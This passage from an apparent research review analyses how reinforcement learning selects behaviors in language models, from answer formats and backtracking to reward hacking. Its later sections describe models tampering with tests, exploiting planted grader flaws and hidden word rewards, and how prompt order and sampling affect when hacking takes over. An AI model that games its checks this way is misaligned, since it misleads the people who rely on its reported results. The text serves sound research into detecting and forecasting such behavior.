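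Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four behaviors in each response. This method can only count behaviors that the trained model writes out. Early in training, one of their models stated its checks explicitly, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the ones that failed. A count of explicit checks would show verification declining, although the model was still rejecting wrong results.

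A program can identify a behavior that has a fixed format. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) recognized one answer format by the name of a Python function and another by a pair of tags, and counted every other response as natural language. A leftover category like this also includes broken code, so its share can rise just because the model makes more formatting mistakes.

Detection errors distort frequency curves predictably. Like the reward checker, a detector has a true-positive rate (TPR) and a false-positive rate (FPR). If the true frequency is p, the measured frequency is FPR + (TPR − FPR)p. The following table assumes a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%.

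| True frequency | Measured frequency | True log-odds | Measured log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | −4.60 | −2.78 |
| 10% | 13.5% | −2.20 | −1.86 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 2.20 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

When the true frequency is 1%, about 85% of the detector's hits are false. The errors also flatten both ends of the log-odds curve, turning a straight line into a curve that is steepest near 50%. The selection model predicts this same shape for GRPO and the plain gradient, so a mediocre detector can make replicator growth look like it came from a different update rule. Researchers can correct for this by hand-labeling a sample of responses to estimate both error rates.

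### Shares, counts and length

*SRPO* counts the responses that contain at least one hit, while Gandhi and colleagues average the number of occurrences per response. The average is 1 if 10% of responses backtrack ten times each and the rest never do, and also if every response backtracks once. The share of responses that backtrack is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. The selection model describes shares. An average count has no upper limit and no log-odds, so we can't use it to test whether growth is logistic.

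A single response can backtrack, verify and set subgoals, so these behaviors are not competing types whose shares add up to 1. Researchers can still apply the selection model to one behavior at a time by treating responses with the behavior and responses without it as the two types.

Longer responses have more room for a keyword. If a keyword appears at random at an average rate of λ per token, the share of responses of length L that contain it is

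$$1-e^{-\lambda L}$$

If a keyword occurs on average once per 2,000 tokens, the share of responses that contain it at least once is 22% for responses of 500 tokens and 86% for responses of 4,000 tokens. The share nearly quadruples even though the model uses the keyword at the same rate. Dividing the number of occurrences by response length removes this effect, but then a model that rechecks its answer once at the end appears to recheck less as its responses get longer.

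### Changing prompts and decoding

Training rollouts are easy to count because they already exist, but their prompts can change during training. After each pass through its data, SRPO drops the questions the model answered correctly in every rollout. The remaining questions are harder on average, and harder questions may call for more rechecking. Suppose a model rechecks its work on 10% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If the share of easy questions drops from one half to one tenth, the overall frequency rises from 35% to 55% even though the model treats each question as before. Counting on a fixed set of test prompts avoids this problem.

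The decoding method also affects the counts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Suppose the first token determines which of two formats a response uses, and the probability of one format rises gradually from 40% to 60% on every prompt. That format's share of sampled responses also rises gradually, but its share of greedy responses jumps from 0% to 100%.

### Zero hits and small samples

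If a behavior has a frequency of 3/n, the chance that it appears in none of n independent responses is about 5%. Finding no instances in 1,024 responses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the frequency is below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 responses with no instances.

Responses to the same prompt are correlated, which weakens the bound. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, n total responses carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 128 prompts with 8 responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,024 responses are equivalent to about 228 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.3%.

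Log-odds plots also can't show steps where a behavior never appears, because the log-odds of zero are undefined. If a behavior has a constant frequency of 0.05%, about 60% of steps with 1,024 rollouts contain no example of it. If the plotting program drops those steps, the average over the remaining ones is about 0.12%, two and a half times the true value. As the behavior becomes more common, fewer steps drop out and the bias disappears, so the early part of the curve looks too flat. Pooling the rollouts of neighboring steps before calculating the log-odds reduces the bias.

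### Answer formats in *Echo Chamber*

The behaviors in most language models come from training data that their developers have not published. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public datasets. All the main mixtures contained general mathematical text. To this the researchers added up to three sets of worked problems, each with its own format:

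- **TinyGSM** has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as a Python function.
- **OpenMathInstruct1** has 1.8 million problems with solutions written as code between special tags.
- **OpenMathInstruct2** has 14 million problems with solutions in natural language.

They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K's training questions, rewarding only correct answers. During training, they measured the share and accuracy of each format on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. These questions stayed the same, so a changing prompt mix cannot explain the curves. With one response per question, the standard error of a share near 28% is about 1.2 percentage points, much smaller than the changes they observed.

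A 150-million-parameter model that had already been trained on all three formats switched almost entirely to Python functions within the first pass through the training questions. Overall accuracy rose fastest during the same period. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 responses improved by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly toward the end.

The winner was not always the format that had been most common or most accurate at the start.

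| Model | Worked problems in pretraining | Winning format | Position before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | Python function | Less common: 28% against 62% for tagged code |
| 150M | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 8 times | Tagged code | More common but less accurate than Python functions |
| 1B | All three | Natural language | Rarest, and less accurate than Python functions |
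| 1B | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Natural language | Less accurate than Python functions |

In most runs, the format with the highest initial accuracy became dominant. In the run with eight repetitions of OpenMathInstruct1, accuracy dropped as tagged code became dominant, then dropped again near the end.

### How well selection explains the formats

The rise of Python functions from 28% fits the selection model, but it is an easy test because none of the three growth laws predicts a long delay for a behavior that already accounts for more than a quarter of responses. Under the replicator equation, the log-ratio of the two formats has to change by only ln(62/28) ≈ 0.8 for Python functions to catch up, compared with 4.6 for a behavior that starts at 1%.

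Selection with constant rewards cannot explain why less accurate formats took over. Accuracy within a format may have changed during training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, and RL may have developed this ability. If so, the replicator equation predicts that natural language should become less common relative to Python functions until its accuracy exceeds theirs, and more common relative to them after that. The separate accuracy curves for each format make this testable at every step.

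Another explanation is that gradient ascent favors common behaviors. Suppose 62% of responses use tagged code and are correct 34% of the time, 28% use Python functions and are correct 35% of the time, and the rest are always wrong. The average reward r̄ is then about 0.31. The gradient for each format's logit is p_k(r_k − r̄), so the logit of tagged code rises 1.7 times as fast as that of Python functions. Tagged code therefore extends its lead for a while despite being slightly less accurate, although Python functions would eventually overtake it.

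Neither explanation accounts for the drop in accuracy, because neither the replicator equation nor exact gradient ascent with small steps can lower the average reward when rewards are constant. The drop must have another cause, such as noise from small batches, errors in PPO's advantage estimates, or a difference between the training and test questions.

GRPO produced a similar anomaly. With all three datasets, the 150-million-parameter model seemed about to settle on natural language when it suddenly switched to Python functions. Accuracy fell sharply during the switch and recovered only afterward. Under selection with constant rewards, one format can rise and then lose to a better one, but accuracy should increase steadily.

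The effect of the KL penalty fits the theory better. When Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 in the PPO run with all three formats, some natural-language responses survived, as the selection model with a penalty predicts. Results with no penalty differed little from those at 0.001. GRPO with a coefficient of 0.01 still converged to Python functions. The researchers suspect this is because their GRPO software adds the penalty to the loss, whereas their PPO software subtracts it from the reward.

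They also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 answers per question, keeps the distinct correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. After three rounds, the shares had shifted only modestly toward Python functions. The shift may have been slow because keeping correct answers only multiplies the ratio of two formats by the ratio of their accuracies. If the accuracies are 30% and 20%, three rounds multiply the ratio by at most 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, which would move an even split to 77%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that another likely cause is that each round started again from the original model.

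After one format has taken over, training may continue to select among variants of it. In a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, PPO made the responses follow the dataset's conventions more closely. More of them copied the question into the function's description, and the model came to use a single style of quotation mark. The quotation marks don't affect the program's result. If both styles earn the same reward, gradient ascent would favor the more common one. The style could also have spread because it appeared in responses that were correct for other reasons.

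### When reasoning behaviors rise

Gandhi and colleagues studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 steps. Both began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. The judge also recorded more verification and backtracking in Qwen's responses, but hardly any in Llama's.

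Before RL, Qwen already used all four behaviors the researchers counted more often than Llama did: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions that displayed the behaviors. After the same RL training, Llama performed as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the example solutions contained the behaviors but reached wrong answers. When the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler instead, Llama scored about 30–35%.

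This experiment changed the starting model but not the RL procedure, so it supports the prediction that a behavior's initial frequency affects how soon it spreads. It does not establish the growth law, which would require comparing onsets across models prepared with, say, 0.1%, 1% and 10% backtracking. Fine-tuning may have made Llama better at backtracking as well as more likely to do it.

In the Llama model that had learned all four behaviors, RL increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and working backward. Each of the two declining behaviors persisted in models that had learned only that behavior and backtracking. This is consistent with a selection model, in which a behavior's growth depends on the reward of the alternatives as well as its own.

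*SRPO* reports that in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, responses with any of the listed phrases were uncommon early in training and became steadily more frequent. Responses also grew longer during the mathematical stage of training, so part of the increase would have occurred even if the rate per token had stayed constant. The word list is broad, so it is hard to tell how much of the rest reflects actual rechecking. The paper also gives examples of the trained model writing code to check a mathematical answer, which are clearer evidence of verification than the word "but".

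### When they don't

Woodward and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already backtracked often, on problems in quantum field theory. They compared 8,000 responses from before training with 8,000 from after it, 100 for each of 80 problems. The average number of backtracks per response barely changed, from 24.2 to 23.9. With an average this high, most responses probably contained at least one backtrack before training, so the share of responses with any backtracking had little room to grow.

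The averages within correct and incorrect responses did change.

| Responses | Backtracks before RL | Backtracks after RL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Correct | 12.9 | 20.6 |
| Incorrect | 31.4 | 27.7 |

Woodward and colleagues conclude that RL redirected backtracking toward problems the model can solve, but some of the change follows from the rise in accuracy from 39% to 54%. Many attempts that would have failed before now succeed, and failed attempts contained more backtracks than correct ones. If the additional correct responses had still averaged 31.4 backtracks, as failures did, the average for correct responses would have risen to 17.9. That would account for about two thirds of the observed increase without any change in how the model backtracks.

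Correct responses also grew from an average of 3,594 tokens to 5,399, so their rate of backtracking rose only from 3.6 to 3.8 per 1,000 tokens. Comparing correct responses to the same problem before and after training would show more clearly whether the model's behavior had changed. The study includes no measurements taken during training, so backtracking could also have risen and fallen in between.

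Changing the reward can reverse the trend. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a bonus to correct responses that stayed below a target length. They tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 16 responses per problem. Backtracking, as labeled by a judge model, fell from over 30% of all counted behaviors to just above 10%.

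A behavior's share of all behaviors can fall simply because the others become more frequent, so the keyword counts are a useful check. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" became less frequent per token, and responses became shorter, so the number of these words per response must have fallen too. This is consistent with selection, since backtracking uses tokens and the bonus favored short responses. Later in training, the keywords became somewhat more frequent again while responses stayed short.

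### A flat curve can hide selection

An overall frequency combines many prompts, and the best strategy may differ between them. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studies this with a task in which a model performs arithmetic on 11 numbers disguised as symbols. In evaluation problems, the model receives a starting value and applies a series of operations. In inversion problems, it receives the final result and must find the starting value.

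The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two strategies. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, and backward reasoning undoes them from the end. Both can solve evaluation and inversion problems, but forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. The example solutions used each strategy half the time regardless of the problem, so the fine-tuned model also chose between them at random.

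The researchers then ran GRPO on longer problems. The model learned within about 40 steps which strategy suited each type of problem, and its accuracy eventually rose from 47% to about 96%. Forward reasoning went from about half of responses to nearly all of them on evaluation problems, and it almost disappeared on inversion problems. Because there were equal numbers of both problem types, the overall share of forward reasoning stayed close to 50%, so a plot of that share alone would not show this selection.

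When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set, the overall share of forward reasoning rose to about the same percentage. These plateaus reflect the mix of problems, though they resemble the effect of a KL penalty that stops a behavior from taking over. Pooling responses across problems can also hide changes in behavior-level entropy. If the two problem types are equally common and the model learns to match its strategy to each problem perfectly, the entropy of the pooled responses stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the average entropy within each problem falls from 0.69 to zero.

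The replicator equation describes this result well if it applies to each type of problem separately. The accuracy of models trained on only one strategy gives a rough estimate of that strategy's reward. Before RL, forward reasoning solved 97% of the longer evaluation problems and backward reasoning solved 12%. On inversion problems, backward reasoning solved 39% and forward reasoning solved 11%. The reward gap is thus about three times as large for evaluation problems as for inversion problems. If the gaps were similar in the model with both strategies, the log-odds of the better strategy should initially rise about three times as fast on evaluation problems as on inversion problems.

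Selection between the two strategies cannot explain all of the improvement. The model with only backward reasoning had no other strategy to select, yet RL raised its accuracy on the longer inversion problems from 39% to 96%. The reward for a strategy therefore changed during training, which violates the constant-reward assumption. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL on short problems like those in the fine-tuning data, the single-strategy models did not improve on the longer ones. The model with both strategies improved from 47% to 60%, mostly on evaluation problems. It got close to 96% only after training on longer problems.

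The model chose the right strategy on problems it had not seen in training, so it must have learned to connect the strategy with the type of problem. A list of independent replicator equations, one per training prompt, cannot represent this generalization.

### Logistic growth and compute curves

Frequency curves resemble another S-shaped curve that researchers use to forecast the results of RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute* (2025) fits the pass rate, the average chance of a correct answer, with a sigmoid in the logarithm of training compute. Such a curve has the form

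$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where C is compute, R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has occurred, and B controls the steepness. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{R-R_0}{A-R}=B\,\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the share of the possible gain achieved so far, and it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. In logistic growth, the log-odds of a behavior instead rise linearly with the number of steps.

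The difference is large. A behavior that grows logistically from 1% to 50% in 500 steps reaches 99% after another 500. If every step uses the same compute, a compute curve with B = 1 that reaches half its gain at step 500 reaches 1% of the gain by about step 5 and 99% only at step 49,500. A good sigmoid fit to compute is therefore no evidence that behaviors spread logistically.

A frequency curve tracks one behavior, while a pass rate averages over many prompts and many ways of solving them. This averaging could produce a smooth curve in log compute. Suppose that each prompt has one rare correct method, and that the initial frequencies of these methods are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1% and 0.001%. Under the plain gradient, the time a method takes to become dominant is proportional to 1/p0, where p0 is its initial frequency, so each tenfold increase in training makes about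 the same number of new methods dominant. The average pass rate then rises roughly linearly with log compute, although the frequency on each prompt follows an S-curve. Under the replicator equation, the time is proportional to ln(1/p0), so the average rises roughly linearly with the number of steps.

The average must level off once the rarest methods have spread, so a log-linear fit, which has no ceiling, can hold only over a limited range. Within that range, it can be hard to distinguish from a log-sigmoid fit. Between 30% and 70% of the possible gain, the sigmoid stays within 1.2 percentage points of the straight line tangent to it at the midpoint. With B = 1, this stretch covers a 5.4-fold increase in compute. At ten times the midpoint compute, the sigmoid predicts 91% of the gain and the straight line predicts 108%, which is impossible if the ceiling is real. Researchers need measurements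 from well beyond the middle of the curve to choose between the two fits.

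## When reward hacking takes over

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the task the reward is meant to measure. For example, a model might write code that passes the automatic tests but doesn't solve the programming problem. Reward hacking is a good test of the selection model, partly because a program can count the hacks. Researchers write a second, stricter check that isn't used in training, and the program counts the rollouts that pass the training check but fail the stricter one. Hacking is also rare in most starting models and common by the end of many runs, so it tests the three growth laws where their predictions differ most.

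### Dating the onset

Papers use different thresholds for the onset of hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) uses 2% of episodes (complete attempts at a task). *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) uses 25% and requires two consecutive evaluations at or above it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses 50%.

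The choice can move the date a long way. Suppose a hack has an initial frequency of 0.1% and reaches 50% at step 100.

| Growth law | Step at 2% | Step at 25% | Step at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation (logistic) | 44 | 84 | 100 |
| Idealized GRPO | 78 | 96 | 100 |
| Plain gradient | 94 | 99.5 | 100 |

On the logistic curve, the onset of hacking is step 44 under one threshold and step 100 under another. A warning sign at step 60 would precede onset only under the second threshold.

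The spacing of the dates also helps distinguish between growth laws. The time from 25% to 50%, divided by the time from 2% to 25%, is 0.39 under the replicator equation, 0.20 under idealized GRPO and 0.09 under the plain gradient. This ratio doesn't depend on the initial frequency or the speed of training, so reporting all three dates would give other researchers a simple test of which law fits.

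Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use pairs of thresholds to date the onset of reward hacking. In their experiments, a second language model sets the reward by grading each response against a list of criteria. They planted a known flaw in this grader, a bonus of 0.5 for responses with some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise of the response itself. They count hacking as having begun when two conditions hold at the same time. The average bonus must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, which happens when 16% to 24% of responses receive it, and the feature must appear in 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the highest-scoring responses. Each of the twelve possible pairs of thresholds gives a date, and they take the most frequent one as the onset.

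In five of the six runs with hacking, the twelve dates were within 46 steps of each other, and in one of those five they were within 4 steps. In the sixth run, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. The second condition measures the feature only among high-scoring responses, and the bonus itself raises scores, so the result overstates the behavior frequency and can't be used directly in a log-odds plot.

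### Simulating a run before it starts

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict when hacking will reach 50% in a future training run. They collected 325 runs under 33 recipes. A recipe is a starting model, an order of prompts and settings such as the learning rate. The runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, using GRPO. They produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. In most runs, a flaw in the environment let the model influence how its own code was tested. In 20 runs, any code that passed the few examples printed in the prompt earned the reward.

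Each rollout is labeled correct, hack or other. In the runs with printed examples, a hack must pass every example and fail every hidden test. An honest attempt that misses some cases therefore counts as "other", which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the hacking curve.

For each prompt, SimHack begins with the log-ratios of "correct" to "other" and of "hack" to "other" in the starting model. It then tracks Δ, the amount by which training has changed each log-ratio. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the rule for behavior k on prompt i is

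$$\Delta_{i,k}(t+1)=(1+\eta A_{i,k})\,\Delta_{i,k}(t)+\eta\, b_{i,k}$$

where η follows the learning rate. The multiplicative term A strengthens or weakens the change so far. The additive term b is a sum over all prompts in the current batch:

$$b_{i,k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{c} a_{j,c}\;w_{(j,c)\to(i,k)}$$

Here n is the number of prompts, c is "correct" or "hack", and a is the average push that behavior c received on prompt j, calculated from advantages as in GRPO. The weight w is how strongly reinforcing c on prompt j changes k on prompt i. SimHack estimates these weights from earlier runs.

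A separate replicator equation for each prompt has no such weights between prompts. In SimHack, reinforcing a hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on all the others. Suppose hacking starts at 10% on one prompt and 0.01% on a second, and the log-odds on the second rise half as fast as on the first. By the time hacking reaches 99% on the first prompt, it has risen thirtyfold to about 0.3% on the second, even if the model has never produced a hack there. The chance of at least one hack among 16 rollouts on the second prompt rises from 0.16% to nearly 5%, and selection on that prompt can begin once a hack is sampled.

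Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe, then used it to predict the larger model's training under eight recipes. They also trained the larger model ten times under each of those eight recipes. They repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half, treating one half as the truth and the other as a prediction to compare with the simulator's.

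| Predictor | Median onset error | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation can beat real runs of the same recipe partly because of how the test works. If one half of the ten runs happens to be early, the other half is late, so the halves differ from each other by twice as much as either differs from the middle of all ten (exactly for averages, approximately for medians). A forecast at the middle of all ten runs would miss by about 12%, and SimHack did about that well. The 23.5% mainly reflects how much repeated runs of one recipe vary.

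For one recipe, both predictors had zero error, presumably because hacking never reached 50%, in which case Deng and colleagues set the onset to the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. SimHack has almost no advantage in predicting when the first fifth of a recipe's runs will have reached 50%, with a loss of 7.9% against 8.3% for the five real runs.

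Reusing the simulator takes little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model takes about 49. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose among orders for the training prompts. In real training, runs with the four orders they picked reached 50% hacking 96.6% later on average than runs with four standard orders. The model's accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

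Reward hacking took over sooner when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct rollouts compete with hacks. Sampling more rollouts per prompt also made hacking take over sooner, as the earlier derivation for small groups predicts. If a hack is very rare and nothing else earns reward, going from 16 to 64 rollouts would double the speed at which it initially spreads.

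SimHack learns from earlier runs with the same prompts and loophole. It can predict when a known hack will spread under a new training recipe, but it cannot predict a hack that was absent from those runs.

### Does a higher initial frequency mean earlier onset?

The selection model predicts that rarer behaviors take off later, other things being equal, but Deng and colleagues found that a starting model that hacks more often can take longer to reach 50%. Prime Intellect got a more regular result in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), where researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word per run. The next table shows how many steps it took for half the stories to contain the word, alongside the predictions of the three growth laws, each scaled to match the 18 steps for "midnight".

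| Word | Initial frequency | Observed | Replicator equation | Idealized GRPO | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 | 56 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 41 | 83 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 58 | 165 |

The order of the words matches the prediction, but no single law fits every word. The replicator equation works for the two common words but predicts much too short a wait for the rare ones. Their waits are between, or close to, those predicted by idealized GRPO and the plain gradient. GRPO with small groups would produce roughly this pattern. The relationship seems steeper below 1%, although Prime Intellect describes it as flatter there. Halving the initial frequency adds about 3 steps to the wait above 1%, and about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean".

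The table is less reliable for the rarest words, however. All the percentages match whole numbers of hits in 640 responses, with one for "Tuesday", two for "copper" and three for "ocean". If that was the sample, the true initial frequency of "Tuesday" could be anywhere between about 0.004% and 0.9%. The table also gives only one time per word, and SimHack's data show how much repeated runs can differ.

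Rewarding one word can also make others more common. When "Tuesday" was rewarded, "iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points, apparently because the model shifted to more adventurous stories in which a weekday fits. Rewarding "copper", which fits into an ordinary forest story, changed the other words very little. Selection acts on whole responses, so tracking many unrelated words could reveal a hidden reward.

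### Competition from correct answers

Prime Intellect's results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues if the reward gap differs between starting models. Prime Intellect gave the same reward for every word and set no other task in these runs. In SimHack's programming problems, a correct solution also earns the full reward. Under the replicator equation, two equally rewarded behaviors keep their ratio, so the frequency of hacks relative to correct solutions matters more than their absolute frequency.

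Suppose one model hacks on 2% of its rollouts for a prompt and solves the problem on 30%, while another hacks on only 0.5% but solves it on 0.1%. If all other rollouts fail, hacking in the first model can't rise above 2/32, or about 6%, but in the second it rises to 83%. Gradient ascent widens the gap because the more common of two equally rewarded behaviors displaces the other, so hacking would disappear from the first model and take over the second. Hacking can therefore take over later, or not at all, in a model that starts out hacking more often.

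An average over prompts doesn't show how hacking is distributed among them. A hacking rate of 1% could mean 1% on every prompt, or 100% on one prompt in a hundred. In the second case, hacking can't spread from that prompt, because all its rollouts earn the same reward.

Competition from correct answers seems a better explanation than sampling noise. In single runs, noise could easily reverse the order in which two models with similar initial hacking rates begin to hack, but Deng and colleagues repeated their recipes and still found large differences. Researchers could test the competition explanation by preparing starting models with the same accuracy on every prompt but different hacking rates, then comparing when hacking begins.

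Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) came close to this experiment in *Countdown-Code*. Their task is the Countdown number game, presented as a small programming project in which the model can solve the puzzle or tamper with the project so that a wrong answer passes. They fine-tuned three models with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 example solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and then ran RL. In all three models, hacking began latest when 5% of the examples were hacks. The number of examples was constant, so the share of hacks must have caused the difference. But replacing correct examples with hacks may also have made the models less accurate, so onset may not depend on the initial frequency of hacking alone.

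In a larger experiment, about 1.2% of some 15,600 fine-tuning examples were hacks. The stronger model that wrote the examples sometimes cheated when it found no solution, and the filter kept every example that passed the tests. After this fine-tuning and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96% of problems, although it had not learned to hack from RL alone. It always tampered with the tests, as in the examples it had seen, which is expected if RL selects among existing behaviors. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without any examples, always changed the puzzle instead. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning but hardly ever hacked, so a small share of hacks in the training data isn't always enough to make a model hack.

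### Task difficulty

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to write a short text that met conditions such as a fixed number of sentences. The hidden reward was for the word "silver". The word reached 50% after 38 steps when the visible score was almost always zero, and after 47 or 51 steps when the visible score was always at its maximum. It took 58 or 77 steps when the model could gradually improve its visible score.

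Prime Intellect's explanation is that each training step carries little information, and the hidden reward gets whatever part of it the visible task leaves unused. GRPO's standardized rewards would produce this effect in a simpler way. If the two rewards have equal weight and 1% of rollouts contain the hack, the standardized reward gap between rollouts with and without the hack is about 10 when all visible scores are the same. The gap falls to about 3 when visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. A task that the model sometimes does well and sometimes badly therefore slows the hack, while one that is too easy or too hard leaves the hack as the only source of differences in reward.

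This also explains the surprising result that hacking became stronger when Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The rule was so hard to follow that the visible score stopped improving.

Another result may have more to do with initial frequency. When the model was instructed not to write about metals, reward hacking took over at step 41 instead of step 64. Mentioning metals in the instruction may have made the word more likely from the start, and counting how often it appears under each instruction before training would settle this. The instruction also made hacking take over earlier in a model with 3 billion parameters, at step 53 instead of step 66. But some of these differences may be chance, because an instruction that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern made hacking take over earlier in the smaller model and prevented it for at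 least 100 steps in the larger one.

### Flawed graders

A hack can also begin with an advantage or a handicap. For each planted flaw, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. The ratio is the odds of the irrelevant feature among responses that did the task well, divided by its odds among the rest.

| Task and feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|
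| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that appeared more often in good responses spread sooner. The selection model predicts this, because a feature's total reward gap includes both the bonus, which is the same in every run, and the quality of the responses that contain the feature. But six runs are not enough to separate this effect from that of initial frequency. Hacking never appeared in two other settings, and Wang and colleagues suspect the features were too rare there for the model to find them in time.

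The format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, although the replicator equation predicts that a larger bonus makes the feature spread faster. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the bonus causes most of the variation in reward, doubling it doubles both the reward gap and the standard deviation, so the advantage stays the same. If responses also differ a good deal in quality, a larger bonus should still make the feature spread somewhat faster.

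Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread of the format feature to its difficulty. When they explicitly asked the model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. If a third of attempts fail, the average bonus per attempt falls by about a third. Under the replicator equation, that would slow growth by about a third, which is too little to explain why the format's transition took 142 steps when the others took between 4 and 46.

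### Rates too low to count

All these comparisons depend on initial frequencies that are often too low to measure by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that lead toward a hack and let it continue. They then weighted each hack by how likely the model was to begin that way by itself:

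$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here E is 1 if attempt i produced a hack and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability of the opening words under the model, and q(y) is their probability under the method that supplied them. To get natural openings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacks without any reasoning, then used the reasoning this copy produced.

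The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated 0.0000003%, while direct sampling gave 0.029%. The estimates were low because the openings led to deliberate hacks, while most early hacks were accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of hacks contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" in their reasoning. These hacks came from ordinary attempts that happened to produce code the checker accepted. If accidental hacks occur once in 10,000 samples and deliberate ones once in a hundred million, a method that finds only deliberate hacks will underestimate the total frequency by a factor of about 10,000.

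In a selection model, "hacking" may therefore consist of two behaviors, accidental and deliberate, with very different initial frequencies. Most hacks counted early in training are accidental, but deliberate hacks may be what later takes over.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, it separated all 6 cases where a type of hack later passed 10% from 10 cases where it did not. This was an easy test, because most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. EleutherAI also trained the model on examples of hacks instead of using RL, so the method still needs to be tested on RL runs.

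EleutherAI's earlier post *Investigating reward hacking* describes RL runs in which hacking rose very slowly or not at all. The researchers trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on problems with 26 different kinds of loophole. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the programs counted as hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that passed because the tests were incomplete, so the true rate of hacking was lower than the measured rate.

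The cross-prompt term in SimHack suggests why. Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models, but a single loophole applied to all prompts in a run, so reinforcing the hack on one prompt could make it more likely on the others. With 26 loopholes, hacking has to carry over from one loophole to another, and EleutherAI found that Qwen3 models do this poorly. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of hack, Qwen3-32B used the other 13 kinds less than 5% of the time unless the prompt asked for hacks. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, used them about 25% of the time.

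### A signal that comes before hacking

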